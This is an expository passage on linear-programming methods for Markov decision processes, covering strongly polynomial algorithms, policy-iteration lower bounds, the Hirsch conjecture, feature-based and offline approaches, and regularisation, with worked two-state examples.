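
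### What counts as fast

The input of a linear program is a list of numbers, and an algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a polynomial in the number of bits needed to write that list. Leonid Khachiyan's ellipsoid method of 1979 was the first such algorithm for linear programming, and Narendra Karmarkar's interior-point method followed in 1984. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, points out that with the ellipsoid method, longer numbers increase the number of operations as well as the time each one takes.

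A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this. Dadush, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity*, state two requirements:

- The number of additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons is at most a polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, whatever their size.
- The numbers that arise along the way never need more than polynomially many bits.

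Some authors drop the second requirement and count only operations. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, point out that repeated squaring computes 2^(2^k) with only k multiplications, although the result has about 2^k bits. Interior-point methods have a similar problem because they compute each point from the previous one, so the numbers can lengthen at every step. Dadush and colleagues give a rounding step that prevents this under certain conditions. Policy iteration does not have the problem, because each round computes V^π from the original data.

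The input for a discounted process includes the discount factor γ. Let h = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. As with the robust program, h can be exponentially large in the number of bits needed to write γ, so an algorithm whose running time is proportional to h is not polynomial when γ is part of the input. If the time grows only with log h, the algorithm can be polynomial but is still not strongly polynomial. When γ is a fixed constant, h and log h are also constants, so neither kind of growth rules out a strongly polynomial running time.

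### Fixed discount: eliminating actions

In 2005, Yinyu Ye gave the first strongly polynomial algorithm for MDPs with a fixed discount factor γ. It is an interior-point method, which moves through the inside of the polytope, and it discards actions once it has ruled them out of every optimal policy. In 2011, Ye proved that Howard's policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's rule are also strongly polynomial for fixed γ. Bruno Scherrer and others later improved the bound for Howard's method.

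The argument for Howard's method is short. Let L be the largest loss V*(s) − V^π(s) of the starting policy over all states.

1. A policy's loss from a state is the expected discounted sum of the slacks, under V*, of the actions it takes. The weights γ^t sum to h, so some action of π has slack at least L/h.
2. A policy that takes an action with slack δ in state s loses at least δ from s.
3. Each round multiplies the largest loss by at most γ, because the new policy does at least as well as one application of the Bellman equation to V^π. After k rounds the loss is at most γ^k L.
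4. As soon as γ^k < 1/h, the loss is smaller than the slack found in step 1. The policy can no longer use that action, and no later policy will either.

Every k rounds thus permanently eliminate at least one action, unless the policy is already optimal. At least one action per state is optimal, so there are at most m − n actions to eliminate. For γ = 0.99 the smallest such k is 459, so with 20 states and 10 actions per state the method needs at most 180 × 459 = 82,620 rounds. In the two-state process k is 2, so the bound is 4 rounds, though the method never needs more than 2 there.

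Graur and colleagues base a standalone algorithm on the elimination idea. Each round starts from some policy π and computes approximate values v, with an error of at most ε in every state. This error changes any advantage by at most (1 + γ)ε, so a state-action pair whose advantage under v is below −(1 + γ)ε cannot belong to an optimal policy, and the algorithm drops it. If ε is small enough compared with the loss of π, the round always drops at least one action that π uses.

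We do not know the loss of π in advance, so it is not obvious how small ε should be. Graur and colleagues solve this by replacing the rewards with the advantages under π. In the new process, π has value 0 in every state, and the largest advantage sets the scale for ε.

For π = (stay, stay), the largest advantage is 1, and the formula in the paper gives ε = 1/9. Suppose the approximate values are (3.1, 5.9), which are within 1/9 of the true values (3, 6). The threshold is −1.5/9, or about −0.17. With these values, staying in state 1 has advantage −0.55 and moving out of state 2 has advantage −4.35, so the algorithm drops both actions. Moving out of state 1 has advantage −0.15, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm keeps that action, and only the optimal policy remains after one round.

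In the worst case, a round may drop only one state-action pair, which makes about m rounds. Choosing π at random reduces the expected number of rounds to about n, up to logarithmic factors. If the pairs are listed from largest slack to smallest, the first one that a random policy uses is typically around |A| places down, because the policy uses each pair with probability 1/|A|. The round drops that pair and every pair above it.

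The table gives the resulting numbers of operations, up to constant factors. The exponent ω, currently known to be below 2.372, describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two square matrices grows with their size.

| Algorithm | Operations |
|---|---|
| Interior-point method (Ye, 2005) | m⁴ log(nh) |
| Simplex method with Dantzig's rule (Ye, 2011) | (n^(ω+1) m + n² m²) h log h |
| Howard's policy iteration (Scherrer) | (n^ω m + n m²) h log h |
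| Graur and colleagues, deterministic, with value iteration | n^ω m + n m² h log h |
| Graur and colleagues, randomised, with an interior-point method | (n² m + n^3.5) log h, times logarithmic factors in m |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies h log h by 200 but only doubles log h, where h = 1/(1 − γ). The gain from the newest algorithm is largest when each state has many actions. With n = 20 states and m = 200 state-action pairs, m⁴ is 1.6 billion, while n² m + n^3.5 is about 116,000. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the bounds scale but do not predict running times.

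### Policy iteration when the discount is part of the input

None of the bounds in the table is strongly polynomial when γ is part of the input. In 1986, Éva Tardos showed how to solve linear programs in a number of operations that depends on the constraint matrix but not on the objective or the right-hand side. Her result does not directly give a strongly polynomial bound for Markov decision processes, because the relevant measure of the matrix still depends on the number of bits in the transition probabilities, as Graur and colleagues explain.

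Deterministic processes, in which every action leads to only one possible next state, are easier to solve. Ian Post and Ye proved in 2015 that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule solves them in strongly polynomial time, whatever the discount factor. Their result left open whether Howard's method, which seems to do more in every round, has the same guarantee.

For processes with random transitions, John Fearnley showed in 2010 that Howard's method can take exponentially many rounds under average reward, and Romain Hollanders and colleagues extended this to discounted reward in 2012. For deterministic processes, the worst known examples took only quadratically many rounds in the number of states, so a strongly polynomial bound was still possible.

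In September 2026, Zhong and Ye's *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) closed the gap by constructing deterministic discounted processes, with at most two actions per state, on which the number of rounds Howard's method takes grows exponentially with the number of states.

The construction makes the policies count in binary. One group of states stores a number, with one action standing for the digit 0 and the other for 1, and a second group stores a copy. Further states detect whether all the lower digits are 1, which decides whether a digit must flip. Over five rounds, the first group changes to the next number while the second still holds the old one, and then the second group copies the new number. The rewards make the gain from setting a digit to 1 larger than the loss from resetting all the lower digits to 0. Each number therefore represents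 a better policy than the one before, and Howard's method passes through all of them.

A counter with d digits uses 118d + 9 states and takes at least 2^d rounds. A 30-digit counter uses 3,549 states and takes more than a billion rounds.

This does not contradict the bound for fixed γ, because 1 − γ in the construction is smaller than 4^(−n), which makes h exponential in the number of states. The example does show that the method is not polynomial in the length of its input, since writing down such a γ takes a number of bits roughly proportional to n, and the whole process has an encoding length of order n².

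Even when every reward is a whole number from 0 to 88, the number of rounds Howard's method needs can grow faster than any polynomial in n. For average reward in deterministic processes, Zhong and Ye prove another exponential lower bound, with at most four actions per state. This bound disproves a conjecture that m rounds are always enough. In that setting, though, Howard's method is strongly polynomial when the rewards are small whole numbers.

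Dantzig's rule remains fast on all of these processes. Zhong and Ye also adapt it to work directly with average rewards in deterministic processes, and prove a bound of order n³m² log²(2n) pivots. They describe the difference between Howard's method and Dantzig's rule as the price of anarchy. In Howard's method, each state makes the change that is best for itself given the old values, while Dantzig's rule makes one change and then recomputes the values. Starting from (move, move) shows the same effect within one round.

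When transitions are random, methods that update one state at a time have no such general guarantee. Graur and colleagues list several variants of the simplex method that need subexponential or exponential time at γ = 1.

### A strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program

A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming uses a number of arithmetic operations that is at most polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, however long the coefficients are. Whether one exists was one of the best-known open problems in optimisation, and in 1998 Stephen Smale put it on a list of challenges for the 21st century. OpenAI solved it on 24 November 2026 and released the algorithm in a preprint, *Strongly polynomial linear programming*. Kalai (2026) reports the algorithm in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*.

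For discounted processes, this means that the number of operations is at most a polynomial in n and m, whatever the discount factor γ. In the occupancy program, γ appears only in the coefficients and does not affect the program's size, so the bound holds even if γ is 1 − 2^(−1000) and even if the transitions are random.

The same holds for the multichain average-reward program and for the occupancy program with cost limits. The elimination argument does not extend directly to cost limits, because an optimal policy may then have to randomise between actions, but a theorem about all linear programs applies without it.

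In mid-2026, Graur and colleagues described the general question as unsolved. On 20 October, five weeks before OpenAI's release, Dadush and colleagues called it an outstanding open question. Their results on discounted processes are still correct, but what they say about the general question is out of date.

Dadush and colleagues also explain an earlier result that limits the design of the new algorithm. Standard interior-point methods follow the central path, a curve through the inside of the feasible set that ends at an optimal solution. They move in straight steps, so they need at least as many steps as the number of straight pieces it takes to stay near the curve. Xavier Allamigeon and colleagues constructed linear programs in which that number is exponential, so no algorithm that only follows the central path of the given program can be strongly polynomial for all linear programs. For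 the program of a discounted process, the number of pieces is at most a polynomial in m times log h, according to a result that Graur and colleagues cite.

Kalai reports that the same release includes a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which the players' interests are opposed and both always see the current state. Parity games reduce to these games, so they now have a polynomial-time algorithm too. The link to parity games, which Zhong and Ye presented as a difficulty for robust processes when the discount factor is part of the input, is therefore no longer a reason to doubt that a small exact program exists.

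### Long paths are not the obstacle

OpenAI also refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on 24 November. The conjecture concerns the diameter of a polytope, which is the largest number of edges that a shortest path between two vertices can have. In the early days of linear programming, Warren Hirsch asked whether the diameter of a polyhedron is always at most its number of facets minus its dimension. A facet is a face one dimension lower than the polyhedron, such as a side of a polygon. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but its diameter exceeded Hirsch's bound by only 5 percent. The polynomial version is the weaker conjecture that the diameter is at most some polynomial in the number of facets and the dimension.

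The refutation also holds when a path can take larger steps than single edges. According to Huiberts, for any function s(f) that grows more slowly than every fixed power of f, there are bounded polytopes with f facets in which some pairs of vertices are more than polynomially many steps apart, even if a step can join any two vertices that share a face of dimension s(f). The dimension of these polytopes also grows more slowly than every fixed power of f. Ordinary edges are the case s(f) = 1. The proof comes with a version checked in the proof assistant Lean.

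A simplex method that visits only exact vertices therefore cannot be polynomial on all linear programs under any pivot rule. Huiberts expects little practical effect because the smallest polytope from the construction has dimension 10^(10^19), and because real solvers slightly perturb the bounds, which Huiberts and coauthors had already shown to give a polynomial simplex method.

Under positivity, the occupancy polytope has the face structure of a product of simplices, as shown earlier. The distance between two vertices is therefore the number of states in which their policies differ, so the diameter is at most n. If every state has at least two actions, the polytope has m facets and dimension m − n, and its diameter equals Hirsch's original bound, m − (m − n) = n. With 20 states and 10 actions in each, any two of the 10²⁰ vertices are at most 20 edges apart.

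The simplex method needs more than a short path, because every step must also improve the return. Such a path always exists too. Let π* be an optimal deterministic policy with state occupancy d*, and let π be a deterministic policy that is not optimal. With a positive μ, the performance difference lemma gives

0 < (1 − γ) μ·(V* − V^π) = Σ_s d*(s) A(s, π*(s)),

where A is the advantage under π. Some term of the sum must be positive. In that state π* takes a different action from π, because the action that π itself takes has advantage zero. Switching π to the action of π* there is an improving pivot. The new policy agrees with π* in one more state, and we never change that state again. Repeating the step leads to an optimal policy after at most n improving switches.

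The policies (stay, move) and (move, stay) differ in both states, and the order of the switches between them matters. Under (stay, move) the values are (2, 1), so moving out of state 1 has advantage 1/2 − 2 = −1.5 and staying in state 2 has advantage 3 + 1/2 − 1 = 2.5. Switching state 2 first raises the normalised return from 0.75 to 2, and then switching state 1 raises it to 2.25. Switching state 1 first would lead through (move, move), where the return is 0.

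The proof uses π* to choose each switch, but an algorithm has to choose without π*, using only the advantages. A positive advantage does not show whether the optimal policy uses that action. From (move, move), staying has a positive advantage in both states. Switching state 2 first reaches the optimal policy, (move, stay), in one pivot. Switching state 1 first leads to (stay, move), then (stay, stay), and finally (move, stay), so the path visits all four vertices of the kite even though its two ends are neighbours.

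In larger processes, a bad choice of improving switches can take many more steps than necessary. With n states and two actions in each, the polytope is a distorted cube with 2^n vertices but a diameter of only n. Victor Klee and George Minty's classic 1972 example of bad behavior in the simplex method is also a distorted cube, on which Dantzig's rule visits every vertex.

We can now construct a short improving path in strongly polynomial time by first solving the linear program, then switching the actions in individual states to those of the optimal policy in the order that the proof gives. This method finds the optimal policy before it constructs the path, so the path isn't needed to find that policy.

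## Using the program when the model is large or unknown

The algorithms in the previous section need a list of all states and the exact transition probabilities. A network of ten queues that each hold up to 99 customers has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ states, so no computer could store its occupancy measure as a table. In other problems the list of states is short, but the decision maker has only records of past transitions.

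When the coefficients of the flow equations are estimated from records, an x that satisfies the estimated equations usually violates the true ones. A state-action pair that never occurs in the records also has no coefficients. For example, if the records contain no move out of state 1 in the two-state process, the best plan they support is (stay, stay), with normalised return 2 instead of 2.25.

Researchers represent x or V with a few parameters, replace exact sums with estimates from random samples, and penalise any x that is far from familiar behaviour. Many methods combine these ideas.

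### Approximating V or x with features

A feature is a number we can compute for any state or state-action pair, such as the total length of the queues. If we restrict V to weighted sums of d features, the value program has d variables instead of one per state. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) credits this idea to Schweitzer and Seidmann in 1985 and its first theoretical analysis to de Farias and Van Roy in 2003.

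The simplest restriction in the two-state process is to use a single feature equal to 1 in both states, so that V is one number c everywhere. The Bellman inequalities then require c ≥ 6, and the program returns V = (6, 6). Its objective is 3, above the true optimum of 2.25, because removing candidates for V can raise the minimum but never lower it. Under this V, the estimated value in state 1 is 1 + 3 = 4 for staying and 3 for moving, so the greedy policy is (stay, stay).

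De Farias and Van Roy's error bound grows with the distance between V* and the nearest combination of features. Their restricted program still has one inequality per state-action pair. They later proposed sampling the inequalities, but their guarantee requires a sampling distribution that depends on the unknown optimal policy.

We can instead restrict x. Suppose the features are the occupancy measures of a few known policies. Any combination whose weights sum to 1 satisfies the flow equations, so only nonnegativity can fail. In the example, take the policies (stay, stay), (stay, move) and (move, move) with weights 3/2, −1 and 1/2:

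3/2 × (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) − (3/4, 0, 0, 1/4) + 1/2 × (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2) = (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0).

This is the occupancy measure of the optimal policy, which is not among the three. Negative weights can therefore lead to a policy better than any of the known ones.

### What a violated flow equation does to the policy

With other features, no combination may satisfy the flow equations exactly. For a nonnegative x, let f(s) be the left side of the flow equation for s minus the right side. Let π be the policy recovered from x and d_x the state totals of x. Then

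d_x = (1 − γ)μ + γP_π^T d_x + f,

while the true state occupancy d of π satisfies the same equation without f. Subtracting the two equations and adding absolute values, as in the uniqueness proof, gives

Σ |d_x(s) − d(s)| ≤ Σ |f(s)| / (1 − γ).

The vector x and the true occupancy measure of π split each state's total among the actions in the same proportions, so the same bound applies to the distance between them. The earlier infeasible vector (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0) has f = (−1/8, 1/8), so the bound is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. This equals the vector's distance to (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), the true occupancy measure of (stay, stay).

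For long-run average reward, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is infinite, and a vector that violates the flow equations only slightly can be far from its policy's true long-run frequencies. The vector (0.98, 0.01, 0.01, 0) violates the undiscounted flow equations by 0.02 in total. Its policy leaves state 1 about once in 100 steps and never leaves state 2, so its long-run frequencies are (0, 0, 1, 0), at distance 1.98 from the vector. *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek, 2018; first published in 2014) bounds this distance by the violation times the policy's mixing time, up to a logarithmic factor. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps until the starting state has little influence, about 99 here. The paper therefore assumes that every policy converges quickly to its stationary distribution. The 2019 paper shows that discounted cost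 needs no such assumption.

Both papers put the violation into the objective. They write x as Φθ, where the columns of the matrix Φ are the features and θ holds the weights, and minimise

cost of Φθ + H × (sum of the negative entries' sizes + Σ |f(s)|).

The algorithm estimates the slope of this function from one random state and one random state-action pair at a time, so the computation per step does not depend on the number of states. To recover a policy, it treats negative entries as zero.

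For discounted cost, the 2019 paper proves that, with high probability, the returned policy costs at most as much as the policy of any θ in the search set, plus three terms: (H + 6/(1 − γ)) times the violation of that θ, a term of order 1/H, and the optimisation error ε. A small H penalises infeasible solutions too little, while a large H magnifies the violation of good ones. If the best θ has violation 0.01, then H = 10 makes H × violation and 1/H both 0.1. In general, choosing H to balance these two terms gives an error of order √violation. The paper does this by trying a grid of values for H, which takes about 1/ε⁴ steps in total.

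This guarantee compares the result with the best policy the features can express, which may be far from optimal. It also requires sampling probabilities that are large wherever the features are large. The papers assume that the user knows such probabilities, which is realistic for sparse transitions or smoothly varying features, but not for every problem.

### Stochastic steps towards the saddle point

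Another approach updates x and V together, using the Lagrangian from the derivation of the two programs:

L(x,V) = (1 − γ) μ·V + Σ x(s,a) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s) ].

As in the game described earlier, the x-player raises L and the V-player lowers it. Neither needs the full sums if a simulator can produce a random next state for any state-action pair:

1. For V, draw a start state s₀ from μ, a pair (s,a) from x and a next state s′. Lower V(s₀) by α(1 − γ) and V(s′) by αγ, and raise V(s) by α, where α is a small step size.
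2. For x, draw a pair (s,a) uniformly and a next state s′. Multiply x(s,a) by exp(η[r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s)]), where η is another step size, and rescale x so that it sums to 1.

On average, V rises in states where x has more occupancy than the flow equations allow. At x = (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), V(2) rises and V(1) falls. These changes correctly make moving out of state 1 more attractive.

Let x_t and V_t be the values at step t and π_t the policy recovered from x_t. The error bound rests on two facts. For an optimal occupancy measure x*, L(x*,V) is the best return for every V, as shown earlier. And L(x_t,V^{π_t}) is exactly the return of π_t, even if x_t violates the flow equations, because the average advantage of a policy's own actions is zero in every state. The loss of π_t is therefore

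[ L(x*,V_t) − L(x_t,V_t) ] + [ L(x_t,V_t) − L(x_t,V^{π_t}) ].

The first bracket, averaged over all steps, is the x-player's regret, or how much better it would have done by always playing x*. If the terms in the exponent are at most G in absolute value, the multiplicative update with a well-chosen η keeps this regret below G√(2 ln N / T) after T steps, where N is the number of state-action pairs. The bound depends on N only through its logarithm. A policy drawn uniformly at random from π₁, …, π_T has an expected loss equal to the average loss over the T steps.

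The second bracket is harder to bound because the V-player must track V^{π_t}, which changes whenever the policy does. *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (Neu and Okolo, 2022) changes the policy slowly and takes many value steps for every x-step. The number of rounds and the number of value steps per round both grow like 1/ε², so the method needs about 1/ε⁴ simulator calls, and halving the error takes 16 times as many.

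That bound does not contain the number of states, but the method assumes that linear features represent the action values of all policies. It also assumes that the features of every state-action pair are a weighted average of the features of a small, known "core set" of pairs. Neu and Okolo call finding such a set the most pressing open question about their result.

### Logged data and coverage

Without a simulator, the decision maker has only a fixed set of n recorded transitions. Neu and Okolo (2024), in *Offline RL via Feature-Occupancy Gradient Ascent*, presented at the AISTATS conference in 2025, treat this case for linear processes, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s,a). The program then needs x only through the vector

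λ = Σ x(s,a) φ(s,a),

the average features under x, which they call the feature occupancy. It has d entries, however many states there are.

The algorithm estimates the transitions by least squares. In each round it picks the value parameters that minimise the Lagrangian for the current λ and policy, raises λ along the resulting gradient, and shifts action probabilities towards actions with higher estimated values. The normalised return of the final policy is then, with high probability, within a constant times

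(C + 1)/(1 − γ) × √(d² log(2T/δ) / n)

of any comparison policy's, where T is the number of rounds, δ the allowed probability of failure, and C the coverage ratio of the comparison policy. C equals λ^T Λ⁻¹ λ, where Λ is the average of φφ^T over the data plus a small multiple of the identity matrix.

C is easiest to read when each state-action pair has its own feature. Let ρ(s,a) be the pair's share of the data. Then C is about Σ x(s,a)²/ρ(s,a). For the optimal x = (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0):

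| Shares of the data | C |
|---|---|
| same as x | 1 |
| (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 2.5 |
| (0.49, 0.01, 0.49, 0.01) | 7.4 |
| no moves out of state 1 | infinite without the identity term |

The data may omit pairs that the optimal policy never uses, because those pairs do not appear in the sum. With shared features, the data may even omit pairs that the policy does use. Suppose the optimal policy divides its time equally between two pairs with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), so λ = (1/2, 1/2). Records of one other pair with features (1/2, 1/2) give C = 1, because in a linear process that pair's rewards and transitions are the average of the first two pairs'.

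Solving the bound for n shows that the required data grows with 1/ε² and with (C + 1)², so moving from the second row of the table to the third takes almost six times as many records. (The paper's discussion gives only one factor of C, but the theorem implies the square.) The running time grows like n². A large coverage coefficient can make the guarantee vacuous even when there are few features. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a linear process with five features and a coefficient of 10,000, and therefore recommends checking coverage before deploying a policy learned offline.

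The value program offers another way to use records. Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a variable Q(s,a) for the value of each action and minimise a positively weighted sum of all Q and V subject to

Q(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) and V(s) ≥ Q(s,a),

only for recorded pairs. The usual methods estimate values for actions outside the data, where neural networks often guess too high. Here such actions never enter the program. If transitions are deterministic, leaving out a pair just removes its inequalities, so the solution never exceeds the true optimal values. Without records of moving out of state 1, the example gives V = (2, 6) instead of (3, 6). Under the same assumption, and if every recorded run ends in a terminal state, the solution is also at least as good as the best recorded return.

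Inequalities that span several steps follow from the one-step ones. For example, V(1) ≥ V(2)/2 and V(2) ≥ 3 + V(2)/2 imply V(1) ≥ 3/2 + V(2)/4. Adding these inequalities leaves the solution unchanged but can speed up learning, because rewards late in a run directly affect the values of early states. With neural networks, Yang and colleagues replace the inequalities with penalties. On the OGBench benchmark, their method matched the average performance of FQL, a strong offline method, and substantially outperformed another, ReBRAC, with half as many parameters.

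### Entropy and the softened Bellman equation

Exact optimisation exploits errors in an estimated model, and ties or near-ties make x jump between vertices. A penalty on x reduces both problems. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017) developed the general theory of convex penalties on the occupancy program in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*. They work with average reward, so they assume that every policy has a unique stationary distribution, but they note that the theory extends to discounted occupancy measures.

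Let π₀ be a reference policy that gives every action positive probability, and let τ > 0 set the strength of the penalty. The regularised program maximises

r·x − τK(x), where K(x) = Σ x(s,a) ln[ π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) ]

and π is the policy recovered from x. K is the average divergence between the action probabilities, weighted by time. Because it is convex in x, the program remains a concave maximisation over the occupancy polytope.

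To find the dual, add the flow equations with multipliers V and write A(s,a) for r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) − V(s). The Lagrangian is

(1 − γ) μ·V + Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) [ A(s,a) − τ ln(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) ].

In each state, the inner sum is largest when π(a|s) is proportional to π₀(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/τ), and its maximum is τ ln Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(A(s,a)/τ). If this were positive in some state, increasing d(s) would raise the Lagrangian without limit. If d(s) is positive at the optimum, it must be exactly zero. Moving V(s) out of the exponent gives the softened Bellman equation:

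V(s) = τ ln Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp( [ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] / τ ).

A smooth average that leans towards the best action now replaces the maximum over actions, and it approaches the maximum as τ falls to 0. The right-hand side still shrinks differences by the factor γ, so V is unique. V determines the policy, and the policy determines x, so the optimal x is unique too, even when the original program has ties. In the earlier tie, where staying in state 1 earns 1.5, the regularised solution for a uniform π₀ and τ close to 0 stays in state 1 with probability about 0.618. This probability exceeds 1/2 because staying keeps the process longer in the state where it can randomise.

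The price is a bias. Let x_τ be the regularised solution. Since it is at least as good as x* on the regularised objective,

r·x* − r·x_τ ≤ τ [ K(x*) − K(x_τ) ] ≤ τ ln |A|

for a uniform π₀. In the original two-state process the bias is much smaller than this bound:

| τ | Stay in state 1 | Move out of state 2 | Loss of return | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.0008 | 0.069 |

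For small τ the probability of a bad action falls roughly like exp(−slack/τ), so only actions with slack comparable to τ cause much loss.

Repeating the calculation with the latest policy as the new π₀ shrinks the bias towards zero, because the loss after k rounds is at most τ ln|A|/k. Neu and colleagues show that the exact version of TRPO, a widely used policy optimisation algorithm, works this way and converges to an optimal policy. They argue that another popular method, which adds an entropy bonus to policy gradients, may fail to converge because its approximations can destroy the problem's convexity.

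### Estimating occupancies by reweighting records

If the penalty compares x with the data's shares ρ instead of comparing action probabilities, the dual becomes an average over the records. Penalising τ Σ x(s,a) ln[x(s,a)/ρ(s,a)] gives the problem

minimise over V: (1 − γ) μ·V + τ ln Σ ρ(s,a) exp(A(s,a)/τ),

with no constraints. The solution gives each pair the weight w(s,a) = x(s,a)/ρ(s,a), proportional to exp(A(s,a)/τ). Methods that estimate this weight are called density-ratio methods, and *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality* belongs to this family. The weight turns a record of what happened under one policy into an estimate for another.

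With uniform data and τ = 1, the weights for the two-state process are about (0.77, 0.64, 2.53, 0.06). Reweighting the data gives x ≈ (0.19, 0.16, 0.63, 0.01), with a return of about 2.09. Weights can also be used to evaluate a given policy directly. For (move, stay) they are (0, 1, 3, 0), and the weighted average of the recorded rewards is its return, (3 × 3)/4 = 2.25.

Weighting cannot create occupancy for a state-action pair with ρ = 0, so poor coverage remains a problem. Random transitions are also a problem because A(s,a) contains the average value of the next state, while each record contains only one next state. Putting that state's value in the exponent overestimates the sum on average.

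*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes what we can prove when function classes replace tables. Zhan and colleagues showed in 2022 that it is roughly enough for the data to cover one optimal policy, provided that one class contains that policy's weights and another contains V*. But their method needs strong regularisation to exclude degenerate solutions, and the resulting bias makes the amount of data needed grow as 1/ε⁶. Halving the error ε therefore takes 64 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the linear method above. Faster rates usually require further assumptions.

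### Staying close to a trusted policy when the reward is wrong

The same penalties help when the reward itself is unreliable. Suppose the program uses a proxy reward r̂ in place of the true reward r, and let x_T be the occupancy measure of a trusted policy, such as current practice. Designers usually check a proxy in familiar situations, so it tends to be accurate where x_T is large. Measure its error there by E, the square root of Σ x_T(s,a)(r̂(s,a) − r(s,a))². For any other x, the gap between the proxy gain and the true gain is Σ (x − x_T)(r̂ − r), and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

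true gain ≥ proxy gain − E√χ², where χ² = Σ (x(s,a) − x_T(s,a))² / x_T(s,a).

Penalising the divergence between occupancy measures protects the true return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed this in 2025 as an alternative to the more common penalty on the divergence between action probabilities.

The divergence between two policies' occupancy measures can be much larger than the average divergence between their action probabilities, because small changes in action probabilities accumulate. In the two-state process with γ = 0.99 and every run starting in state 1, the trusted policy leaves state 1 with probability 0.0001 per step and never leaves state 2, so it spends 1% of its discounted time in state 2. A new policy that instead leaves state 1 with probability 0.01 per step spends 50% of its discounted time in state 2. The average divergence between their action probabilities, as measured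 by K, is only 0.018, while the divergence between their occupancy measures is 1.63, about 90 times larger.

Suppose that the proxy reward for staying in state 2 is 3 but the true reward is −3, and that the reward for staying in state 1 is still 1. The new policy gains 0.97 under the proxy reward but loses 1.96 under the true reward. A penalty on action probabilities needs a coefficient above 53 to make the new policy unattractive, and a coefficient that large would also block changes of action that hardly affect where the process goes. With the occupancy penalty, a coefficient of only 0.6 is enough. The bound above gives −1.98, close to the true change of −1.96.

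The protection depends on which states the trusted policy visits. If that policy never visits a state, χ² is infinite for any policy that does, so the penalty rules out every such policy, including those that would be real improvements.

### Differentiating through the program and transforming it

If a model predicts transitions and rewards from other data, such as demand forecasts, we can train it to produce good decisions instead of accurate predictions. That requires the derivative of the optimal x with respect to the predictions. Earlier methods solved a linear system with one row per state-action pair. Zhao, Karunakaram and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs*, differentiate the occupancy program instead. They assume that μ is positive everywhere. Let x_B be the positive entries of the optimal vertex, one per state, and H_B the matching columns of the flow equations.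 While the optimal policy does not change, H_B x_B stays constant, so

dx_B = −H_B⁻¹ (dH_B) x_B.

With 20 states and 10 actions, the matrix is 20 × 20 instead of 200 × 200. In the example, suppose again that staying in state 2 fails with probability q. At q = 0, the formula gives derivatives of 3/8 for x(1, move) and −3/8 for x(2, stay), so the return falls at a rate of 9/8 as q increases.

A predicted x satisfies the flow equations for the predicted transitions but not necessarily for the true ones, which can mislead the training. If the true q is 1/2 and the model predicts 0, its x = (0, 1/4, 3/4, 0) appears to have a reward of 2.25 under the true rewards, although no policy can earn more than 1.8. Zhao and colleagues correct the score by adding the true optimal values times the flow violations, which here subtracts 0.45 and gives 1.8. They also add a quadratic penalty on the violations,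 so that only an x that is optimal for the true process minimizes the loss. The derivative still jumps when the optimal policy changes, so they average the solutions of several versions of the program, each with randomly combined constraints. This reduces the jumps in practice but removes the guarantee. To handle many states, they learn to group states softly into M clusters, which shrinks the matrix to M × M. On three tasks, their methods had lower regret than the earlier approaches and needed much less computation.

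*Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Li, 2026) uses a matrix T to map every occupancy measure of one process to an occupancy measure of another. Both processes have the same number of states and state-action pairs, so the map reorganises a problem without making it smaller. The paper gives linear conditions that certify a given T, and uses such maps to split a process into independent parts and to turn linked uncertainty about transitions into the rectangular kind that robust methods can handle.

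For example, suppose that in the two-state process each action has a 10% chance of being executed as the other one. Let T send 90% of each state-action pair's occupancy to the same pair and 10% to the other action in that state. T then maps the occupancy measures of the unreliable process to a smaller kite inside the reliable one's, because no policy in the unreliable process can stay, or move, more than 90% of the time in any state. Solving the reliable process gives 2.25, but the unreliable one can earn at most 1.92. To get the right answer, we must add linear constraints to the occupancy program that require the solution to be T times a nonnegative vector.
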